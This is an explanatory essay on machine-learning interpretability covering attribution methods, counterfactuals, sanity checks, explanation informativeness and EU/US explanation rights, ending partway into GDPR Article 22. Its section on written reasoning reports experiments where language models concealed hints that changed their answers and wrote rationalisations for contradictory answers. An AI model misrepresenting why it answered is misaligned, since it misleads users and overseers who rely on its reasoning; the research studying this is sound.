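# Interpretability as a basis for AI safety audits, explanation rights and trust in automated decisions

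## What interpretability means and what it is supposed to achieve

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Such a model turns inputs (the entries on a loan application, an X-ray, a question in English) into outputs (a credit score, a diagnosis, a paragraph of text). Developers choose a training procedure, which derives the model's rules from data. A person can often read those rules in a small model. But a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and nobody can read them like ordinary code.

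People wanted computer systems whose reasons they could inspect before modern neural networks existed. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, came with an explanation component. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that rule-based systems of that kind could simply display the rule they had executed, which a modern neural network cannot do. Hopes for interpretability have grown since then. Advocates now expect it to help auditors find dangerous systems, give people the reasons for decisions about them, show doctors and loan officers when to trust a recommendation, and let developers shape a model while they train it.

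### Interpretability, explanation and transparency

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applicants and publishes where the training data came from, how often the model wrongly predicts default, and how the error rates compare across age groups. This is transparency, the disclosure of information about a system. An applicant whom the bank refuses can read all of it and still not know why they were refused, and the bank's own staff may not know either. The applicant lacks an explanation, an account for a particular person of why the model produced this output. (An explanation can also cover how a model behaves in general.) If the bank published the network's parameters too, it would be more transparent, but the model would be hardly any more interpretable, because the reader would face millions of numbers. The bank could also give an explanation without being transparent, by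 truthfully telling the applicant that another £15,000 of income would have changed the answer while publishing nothing about the system.

Writers do not use "interpretability" and "explainability" consistently. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found no common definition of "explainability" among the bodies that use the term. US regulators use it to mean how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD uses it to mean giving affected people easy-to-understand information. The paper reserves "interpretability" for a model's inner workings and "explainability" for the reasons behind its outputs, and acknowledges that NIST, the US standards agency, defined the two terms the other way round in 2023.

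"Transparency" also has several meanings. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, use it for access to a model's architecture, data or parameters. According to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), the EU's AI Act uses it more broadly, to include technical documentation and anything that helps an organisation interpret the output of a system it deploys. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes it as the opposite of a black box, which is close to what others call interpretability. So two people who disagree about whether a model is "transparent" may only be using the word differently.

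### Models that people can read and models that need explaining

Some models are inherently interpretable, meaning they are simple enough to read directly. A bank's scorecard might give an applicant three points for five years of accounts in good standing and two for a low debt ratio, subtract two for each recent late payment, and approve anyone with four points or more. An applicant with a good history, a low debt ratio and one late payment scores three and is refused. A clerk can do the sum by hand and see, without a separate explanation tool, that the applicant would have been approved without the late payment. Real lenders have worked in roughly this way. Lipton cites the credit-scoring company FICO, which gave interpretability as a reason for training its models with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Building good models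 of this type takes work, though, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists the optimisation of sparse decision trees and of scoring systems among ten open challenges.

A model's readability depends on its size as much as its type. Lipton's strictest test, "simulatability", is whether a person could work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. A very deep decision tree and a linear model with thousands of inputs both fail this test, and a compact neural network might do better than either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes. Even a small model's weights can be misleading when read one at a time. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

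Models too big to read can be given post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, often just by feeding the model inputs and recording the outputs. This lets a developer keep a complex model that performs well. Whether complexity improves accuracy is disputed. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), cites sources that assert a trade-off between readability and accuracy, and also the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that in many cases readable models are just as accurate. Unlike a scorecard, which can be read directly, a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may be wrong about it, and formal results limit how far better methods can fix this.

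Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as a refusal, while a global one covers the model's overall behaviour. The scorecard offers both, since the table of points is global and one applicant's sum is local. A local explanation of a black box may hold only for very similar cases, so it may not describe the model as a whole. Lipton notes that for an image classifier, changing a single pixel can yield a very different map of which pixels mattered. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate global explanations mainly with developers, model validators and regulators, and local ones with customers.

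According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), developers want explanations for debugging, decision-makers want them to judge how far to trust a system, and affected people want them to seek recourse. Researchers often built explanation methods with developers in mind, so it is uncertain how well the methods suit everyone else. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes operators who monitor a system and can stop it from operators who must validate each output before anyone acts on it. Regulators and auditors tend to want rigorous documentation, which can conflict with the simplicity that end users want, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns.

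### The main tools

**Feature attribution** divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. LIME, a popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. SHAP, another popular method, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It treats each input as a player and averages the difference that input makes over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model puts a typical applicant's default risk at 10%. Substituting a particular applicant's income raises it to 20%, substituting only their late payments raises it to 25%, and substituting both raises it to 45%. Income adds 10 points if substituted first and 20 if substituted second, so its share is the average, 15. Late payments add 15 or 25,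 so their share is 20. The shares sum to the 35-point difference between this applicant's risk and the typical applicant's.

A **counterfactual explanation** states what change in the inputs, with all else constant, would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000 but would have offered it at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible. However, several counterfactuals usually fit one decision, and the smallest may not be the most useful because it may involve something the person cannot change. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time, and they argued that none of these aims requires describing the model's internal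 logic.

**Probes** examine a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce when it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from these numbers. For example, to find out whether a language model's activations carry a word's part of speech, researchers train a probe on activations for words whose part of speech they know, then check its accuracy on new words. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

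**Sparse autoencoders** are for cases where nobody knows in advance which property to look for. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so reading them one by one goes badly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations *h* as a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *h* from it with a table of directions *D*. In its basic version, training minimises

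‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises having many or large active entries, and λ sets the balance. Each entry of *z* is a "feature". People, or another language model, look at the texts that activate it most strongly and propose a label. The label is a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal role.

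Only systems that produce language can provide **written reasoning**. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Because a model generates each word from the words before it, these steps can influence the answer, but a justification that a user requests afterwards cannot. Neither kind of text is a direct record of the model's computation. Lipton described this problem before chatbots were common, using a system in which one model played a game and a second model described the first one's strategy in words. The developers had trained the second model to reproduce what human players had said, so its explanations could sound right without describing the first model's choices.

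Later evidence on whether models can report on themselves is mixed. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models sometimes detected a concept that researchers had injected into their activations. They also cite an experiment in which models were no better at predicting their own temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) than that of other models. People are a poor benchmark for this ability, since Phillips and colleagues reviewed how well humans explain their own judgements and concluded that such explanations are largely unreliable.

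### Why a good test score might not be enough

Developers normally judge a model by its accuracy on data they held back from training. Lipton traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between that score and the consequences of using the model. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but only productivity is easy to express as a number. Lipton also cites a model, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Patients with asthma had died less often in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive. The held-back data contained the same pattern, so the mistake would have improved the model's test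 score, but a doctor reading the model might have caught it.

Lipton's paper is a founding text on interpretability, though much of it is criticism. Lipton found that the term had no agreed meaning and that researchers gave diverse and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretability. Trust was a popular reason, but if trust only means confidence that a model is accurate, a good enough accuracy score is sufficient and interpretability adds nothing. Lipton also warned that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" to disguise discrimination.

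Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that nobody can fully specify the goal or test for it. They say many systems, such as postcode sorters, ad servers and even aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because engineers have studied and validated the problem so well in real use that people trust an imperfect system. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify and reason about the error in an uncertain estimate of a missile's position, but they cannot do this with a requirement that nobody managed to state.

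Their cases include safety, where no one can list every way a complex system might fail, and ethics, where "fair" lending is too abstract to encode and people think of some biases only afterwards. Objectives can also be wrong. A clinical system, for example, might optimise cholesterol and ignore whether patients will stick to the treatment. They argue that in such cases, people who can see the system's reasoning can check it against criteria that no one wrote down.

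This is a convincing argument that test scores leave something out. Whether explanations supply what is missing is a separate question. The aircraft example counts against the assumption that high stakes alone create a need for explanations, since extensive validation was enough there. Doshi-Velez and Kim were themselves unhappy with the evidence, writing that researchers mostly relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

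### The argument in four premises

Every use of interpretability needs the same chain to hold:

1. The method yields an account of the model's behaviour.
2. The account is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually caused the output.
3. The reader understands it.
4. The reader can act on it.

Phillips and colleagues ask for nearly the first three: a system should supply reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how it reached its output, and the intended audience should understand them. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make the demand for action in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They want the field to judge its work by the decisions it enables, specifically those that people would not otherwise have made. That standard is demanding. For 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer flagged the work as not actionable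 enough.

An explanation can be faithful to a model without being understandable, or the reverse. A log of every calculation in a neural network is faithful but useless to nearly everyone. An applicant can easily understand "insufficient credit history" even when the model in fact relied on a postcode. There is also a trade-off between the two, because shortening an explanation to make it easier to follow leaves out part of what the model did. Human experts struggle with this too. Phillips and colleagues cite research finding that most types of explanation forensic scientists give to juries are misleading or prone to confusion. Researchers can at least measure understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest giving people an explanation and a new input and asking them to predict the model's output, or asking what would have to change for the output to be different.

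How much each premise has to bear depends on who is reading and what they need to do.

| Use | Reader | Action wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a decision | The person it affects | Contest it, correct an error, or change their circumstances |
| Supporting a human decision | A doctor, loan officer or other operator | Follow the system when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong |
| Auditing a system | An auditor or regulator | Approve it, block it or investigate further |
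| Shaping a model in training | A developer | Change the data, the objective or the model itself |

An applicant refused by a bank may need only a counterfactual, which claims only that a different input would have produced a different output. The bank can check this by running the model again. Lipton requires more of an explanation used to contest a decision. It must make claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. How far the law grants a right to any of this is disputed. An operator at a bedside has little time, so a faithful explanation that takes an hour to absorb is no help. Auditors have the time and training to study one, and for them faithfulness matters most, because a clear but wrong explanation could lead them to approve a dangerous system. Developers can recover more easily from a bad explanation, provided that they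 test the changed model and the test covers the behaviour they were trying to fix.

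## Whether explanations describe what the model actually does

A faithful explanation matches what actually caused the model's output, whether or not the model was right. If a bank's network refuses someone because of their postcode, a faithful explanation gives the postcode as the reason, even if that is a bad reason. Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflate the two. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects how the program reached it. They thought a convincing but unfaithful explanation might be the worst possible outcome in that situation.

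People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need an explanation. Researchers cannot infer faithfulness from users' performance either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The nicer-looking highlights would sway users and so improve their performance, even though they are unrelated to how the system works.

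A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the model's reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers relied on assumptions instead. Some assumed that two models reason alike if they make the same predictions, or that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs that get similar outputs. Others assumed that each part of an input contributes independently of the rest, which is false in ordinary cases.

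### A Shapley attribution by hand

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a refusal risk, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.50. The risk is 0.10 for an applicant with neither low income nor high debt, 0.30 with low income alone, 0.20 with high debt alone, and 0.70 with both. An applicant with both is refused and wants to know why.

SHAP gives each input *j* the share

Φ*ⱼ* = Σ [ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*J* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*J*) ]

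where *d* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set *J* of the other inputs. In the most widely used version, *v*(*J*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *J* have this applicant's values and the remaining inputs vary as they do across the population. The fraction is the weight that comes from counting all the orders in which inputs could arrive. With two inputs, both weights are ½. To keep the arithmetic short, take the applicant with neither problem as the baseline instead of a population average:

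- Income: ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.35
- Debt: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.25

The shares add up to 0.60, the whole gap between 0.10 and 0.70. The lender would approve if the applicant fixed either income or debt, since fixing income lowers the risk to 0.20 and fixing debt lowers it to 0.30. But an applicant who reads the shares would probably conclude that income is the main problem and debt the lesser one, even though paying off a debt may be much easier than getting a raise.

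The shares mislead here because the two problems interact. Separately they add 0.20 and 0.10, but together they add 0.60. Shapley's rule splits the extra 0.30 equally, and a reader can't tell from the shares that it existed. Several quite different models produce exactly the same shares for this applicant. Those below all give 0.10 with neither problem and 0.70 with both.

| Model | Low income alone | High debt alone | What would reverse the refusal |
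|---|---|---|---|
| A (the one above) | 0.30 | 0.20 | Repairing either one |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | Repairing income, but not debt alone |
| C | 0.65 | 0.55 | Only repairing both |

An applicant who receives "income 0.35, debt 0.25" cannot tell which of these models the lender uses. The shares are correct for all of them, but they probably do not provide the information the applicant wants.

### Why LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals give different answers

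LIME fits a linear regression to the model's outputs on altered copies of a case. Each weight estimates how steeply the output rises with one input across those copies, so the weights depend on how far the copies differ from the original. Suppose LIME uses only the original applicant and the two versions with one problem fixed. A linear fit then matches all three risks exactly, with weights of 0.50 for income and 0.40 for debt, but it predicts an impossible risk of −0.20 for someone with neither problem. If LIME counts all four kinds of applicant equally, the weights become 0.35 and 0.25, the same as the Shapley shares, but the fit misses every risk by 0.075.

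A counterfactual method searches for the smallest change *v* that moves the applicant *x*₀ across the decision boundary:

minimise ‖*v*‖ subject to *c*(*x*₀ + *v*) ≠ *c*(*x*₀)

where *c* is the decision. Both single repairs qualify in this example. The method's choice between them depends on how its developer measures distance, for instance on whether £5,000 of income counts as a bigger change than £5,000 of debt. Most practical programs also use a heuristic search, which finds a fairly close point without any guarantee that it is the closest.

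LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations could give the same applicant different answers without any of them being a mistake, because each method measures something different. LIME estimates the model's slope near the applicant and might give weights of 0.50 and 0.40. SHAP averages over hypothetical applicants and might give shares of 0.35 and 0.25. A counterfactual gives one change that would reverse the decision, such as paying down debt.

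Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the methods' raw numbers were not comparable, since LIME produces regression coefficients and SHAP produces shares. But they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order, and in which direction. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

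Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measurements. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top *k* inputs that two explanations share:

|top*ₖ*(*A*) ∩ top*ₖ*(*B*)| / *k*

A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts only inputs that both explanations give the same rank. The study compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods based on gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly). The data covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

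The defendants' data came from COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement looked better, but the dataset has only seven inputs and the comparison used the top five, so any two lists had to share at least three. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words at the same rank. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. LIME and SHAP were an exception on photographs, where they agreed closely on which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

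Next, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and picked the one they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements it was part of and one of the gradient methods in 7.0%. The usual reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent, that its explanation matched the participant's intuition, or that people normally use LIME and SHAP for this kind of data. Matching intuition only makes an explanation plausible, so about a third of the reasons had nothing to do with the model. The paper also reports that 12 of 14 respondents (86%) resolved disagreements at work with arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. The other two mentioned measuring how well an explanation fits the model.

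Methods can disagree without any of them being unfaithful, as the loan example shows, and they can agree because they share a flaw, so comparing them does not prove whether an explanation is faithful. To find out whether an explanation depends on the model at all, researchers have to change the model and check whether the explanation changes.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

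*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps describe what an image classifier has learned. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classification. If it describes what the network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning.

The first test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the new maps with the original. The second test shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Because the shuffled labels had no connection to the images, this network did no better than chance on new images. The test then compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

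Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and a variant of it failed. Guided backpropagation drops negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network. In the first test, its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

Two other methods, which both multiply the gradient by the image itself, gave mixed results. A person could still make out the bird in their maps after several layers had become random, so someone checking by eye would have thought the maps were fine. But the signed importance scores had lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers changed.

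Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images might explain some of the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one could both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

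Yona and Greenfeld accept that people should not use a method whose output doesn't depend on the model, but they conclude that the test may be too weak to rank methods, since guided backpropagation and plain gradients both pass on the new tasks. This weakens the case for banning guided backpropagation. But a map that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything is still a problem for someone debugging a classifier of ordinary photographs.

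The concern now extends beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because they did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against an explicit alternative hypothesis.

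*Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) reports that popular explanation methods systematically give importance to inputs that are statistically independent of what the model is trained to predict. Such explanations can still be faithful, because a model can make good use of these inputs, for example to subtract noise from another input. But a doctor who takes the highlighted input to be a sign of disease would be wrong, even if the explanation is right about the model.

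### When an explanation rules anything out

A faithful explanation may tell people nothing new. For example, "The lender refused you because the model scored you at 0.70" is faithful, but it only repeats the model's prediction. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that explanations of complex models often add no information to the prediction.

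Their framework works by elimination. Start with a class *F* of all the models that the lender might be using, given what the applicant knows about it. When the applicant sees their score, they can discard every model in *F* that would have scored them differently. Call the remaining models *P*, for prediction. When they also see an explanation, they can discard the models that would have produced a different one. Call what is left *E*. Now draw a random sample *S* of other people and list every pattern of predictions that models in *P* could make for them. The explanation is informative if

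Pr( *E* restricted to *S* ⊊ *P* restricted to *S* ) > 0

for a large enough sample. In words, there must be some chance that the models in *E* cannot produce all of those patterns. If they always can, the explanation has told the applicant nothing about how the model treats anyone in the sample that the score had not already told them.

The Shapley shares in the loan example barely pass this test. They rule out any model unless it makes low income alone exactly 0.10 riskier than high debt alone. With many continuous inputs and no limit on model complexity, the explanation no longer provides even this much information. For gradients, the proof starts with any rival model that gives the applicant the same score and changes it only in a region around the applicant too small to contain anyone in the sample. This change can produce whatever gradient the explanation reported without altering the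 rival's predictions for the sample. The proof for SHAP is harder because SHAP depends on a larger part of the input space, but a deep enough decision tree can isolate each sampled person in a separate tiny region and still match the reported values.

The results also cover anchors, a method that explains a decision by reporting a rule such as "income under £20,000 and debt over £10,000". The model makes the same decision for most people who satisfy the rule.

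| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on how steep it is | There are limits on the steepness and on how fast the steepness changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
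| Counterfactual, not guaranteed to be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the function's steepness does and the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |

A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest is informative for all of these models, because the applicant learns that everyone closer to them than that point gets the same decision as they did. But the usual search programs do not guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest.

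Collecting more explanations does not help. Günther and colleagues show that the negative results hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, provided the rules do not overlap). This undermines the common practice of averaging many SHAP explanations to describe a model as a whole, at least for users who want certainty.

They also separate informativeness from faithfulness more sharply than the trivial example does. Some models just add up a separate function of each input. For these, SHAP recovers each input's exact contribution minus its average, which is about as faithful as an explanation can be. But if the functions can be arbitrarily jagged, SHAP is still uninformative, because you can't infer the contribution of an applicant's income at £20,100 from its contribution at £20,000.

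The theorems are clearer than their importance for a real lender. The negative results allow for any function in the class, including ones that no normal training procedure would produce, and they require the applicant to rule out models with certainty. Günther and colleagues cover only tabular data and leave high-probability arguments for future work. They say that explanations remain useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code.

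The positive results are weak too, because an explanation counts as informative if it has any chance above zero of excluding one pattern of predictions. The proof for trees of depth *K* relies on a sample of about 2*ᴷ* people, which is around a billion at depth 30. If a lender discloses a depth limit of 30, its SHAP explanations become technically informative but hardly help the applicant. An explanation should therefore come with a guarantee about the model's stability near the applicant, for example that nobody within £2,000 of their income and debt gets a different decision.

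*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), also from Germany, has a similar message but proves a different result. It examines whether common explanations can reveal that a particular decision was wrong. Decisions are judged by the lender's own standard, which is to lend when *p*(*x*), the true probability that people with inputs *x* repay, exceeds a threshold τ. The model only estimates *p*, so its decisions can be wrong.

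People hope an explanation will expose a model's error by clashing with common sense, but the clash may not show which decision is wrong. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the model would have approved someone almost identical to the refused applicant. If the two people deserve the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be the approval rather than the refusal.

LIME provides even weaker evidence that a decision is wrong. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chance of approval, when a larger loan should lower it. If LIME's linear fit is good enough, this proves that the model's probability estimate is wrong for this applicant or a similar one. The estimate for this applicant could still be right, and the error might be too small to change anybody's decision. Anchors can reveal that the model makes a wrong decision for this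 applicant or a similar one, but it can't show that this applicant's decision is the wrong one either.

Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most models make errors somewhere, so finding an error is little reason to overturn a decision. More faithful explanations would not fix this problem, because they already grant that the explanation is accurate and the person's intuition is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that the lender is honest, whereas Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) warn in *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a provider whose interests oppose the recipient's might manipulate the explanation.

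### Rudin's alternative

Because of problems like these, Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead. According to Leonelli's *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), she objected that post-hoc explanations are unstable, often unfaithful to the model, and offer no formal guarantee of accountability. A scorecard avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations because people can read the actual rule used to make the decision.

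Jacovi and Goldberg object to this on two grounds. First, they say the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Many researchers thought that attention, the mechanism by which a language network weighs some words more than others, was interpretable by design, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful explanations. Second, they think critics of post-hoc methods demand too much. Every explanation simplifies, so it will always depart from the model on some input, and finding one such input proves little. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs, and then ask whether that is enough for the purpose.

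Neither point weakens Rudin's argument about credit scoring much. Attention is one part of a large network, whereas a clerk can check a scorecard by adding up the points. A graded measure of faithfulness is fine for a developer, who can tolerate some bad explanations, but a refused applicant gets only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is good.

The main practical objection to requiring readable models is that, if they make more mistakes, more people who would have repaid will be refused. Krishna and colleagues' experiments on tabular data do not show that deep networks are more accurate than simpler models, although their paper states the common view that deep networks often are. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression and a neural network both scored 84%, and two methods that combine many decision trees scored 82% and 83%. On the German credit data, logistic regression scored 74%,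 the neural network 70%, and the tree-based methods 69% and 75%.

This evidence is limited. The study was about explanations and was not designed to compare the models at their best. The German test set had 200 people, so a four-point gap is eight people and could easily be chance. The COMPAS task was to reproduce another algorithm's risk category, which may be easier than predicting what a defendant will do. Still, a lender with a table of twenty inputs should not assume that a readable model will be less accurate, because it can train both kinds and compare them.

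The same study, however, used neural networks to sort news articles and recognise objects in photographs, and did not try a readable model for either task. Leonelli argues that when Rudin wrote, organisations could still choose between a readable model and a black box, but that for many tasks they no longer can, because a decision tree cannot replace a large language model.

Leonelli proposes moving the reasoning out of the language model. In an assessment for welfare benefits, for example, the model would only extract facts from the documents. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables and the probabilities linking them, would draw the conclusion. Experts would approve the network in advance, and people could inspect and challenge it. But the language model would still have to translate messy text into the network's variables, and Leonelli calls this step unsolved. If the model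 gets someone's employment status wrong, the network will calculate correctly from false information.

Rudin's choice between readable models and black boxes leaves out a middle option. Whether explanations are informative depends on how simply a model behaves, and a model can behave simply without being readable. For example, a neural network with millions of parameters could have a guaranteed limit on how fast its output changes with its input. Nobody could read the network, but a counterfactual reported with its score would give reliable information about similar applicants. Günther and colleagues cite work that trained networks with such a limit and argued that they had desirable properties for explanation.

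### A language model's written reasoning

The steps a language model writes before it answers, known as its chain of thought, can influence the answer, but they are not always a faithful explanation of it. They can leave out something that affected the answer or include material that made no difference.

As with image classifiers, nobody can observe the model's true reasoning to compare it with the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, which make different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. It adds that the conclusions can vary by task and model. Two experiments from 2025 show how large the difference can be.

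In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning omits what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, a reader of the reasoning would have come away with a wrong idea of why the model answered as it did.

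In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether one thing was bigger than another and then whether the second was bigger than the first. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both and wrote a coherent-looking argument each time, so at least one of the two arguments must have been a rationalisation. They put the rate of this behaviour at 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek's R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

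R1's reasoning was misleading 61% of the time by one measure and well under 1% of the time by the other. These figures do not conflict, because the tests covered different cases. The hint experiment counted only cases where researchers had changed the model's answer with a hint it had a reason not to mention. The swapped questions could catch only a bias strong enough to make a model contradict itself, so they would miss a model consistently swayed by the same irrelevant fact. Neither figure measures how often a model's reasoning is faithful in ordinary use, and developers have since replaced all of these models.

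Neither experiment covers a model that reports which inputs mattered, as an attribution method would. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three language models, which decided whether two database records describe the same thing, such as one book listed by two shops. Across ten datasets, the models explained their own decisions by scoring the parts of each record and by proposing changes that would reverse the decision. The explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and they fitted poorly with what happened when the records were changed.

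Established post-hoc methods, which this section has mostly criticised, were significantly more trustworthy than the model's own explanations in the same tests. However, they have to run the model many times for each explanation, which takes too much computation to be practical with a large language model. Teofili and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches, using the model's own account as a first guess about where to look and a post-hoc method to check it. This produced explanations of comparable quality with as little as a tenth of the computation.

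## What the law requires people to be told about automated decisions

Applicants who are refused credit cannot run the lender's model, so what they learn about the decision depends largely on what the law requires others to tell them. In the European Union, people have a right to an explanation of significant decisions that software makes on its own. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this right existed, until the EU's highest court confirmed it in February 2025 in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. In the United States, lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a computer or a bank manager made the decision.

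### Articles 22 and 15 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations in the EU handle personal data since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, the organisation must base it solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the GDPR's examples of a similarly serious effect.

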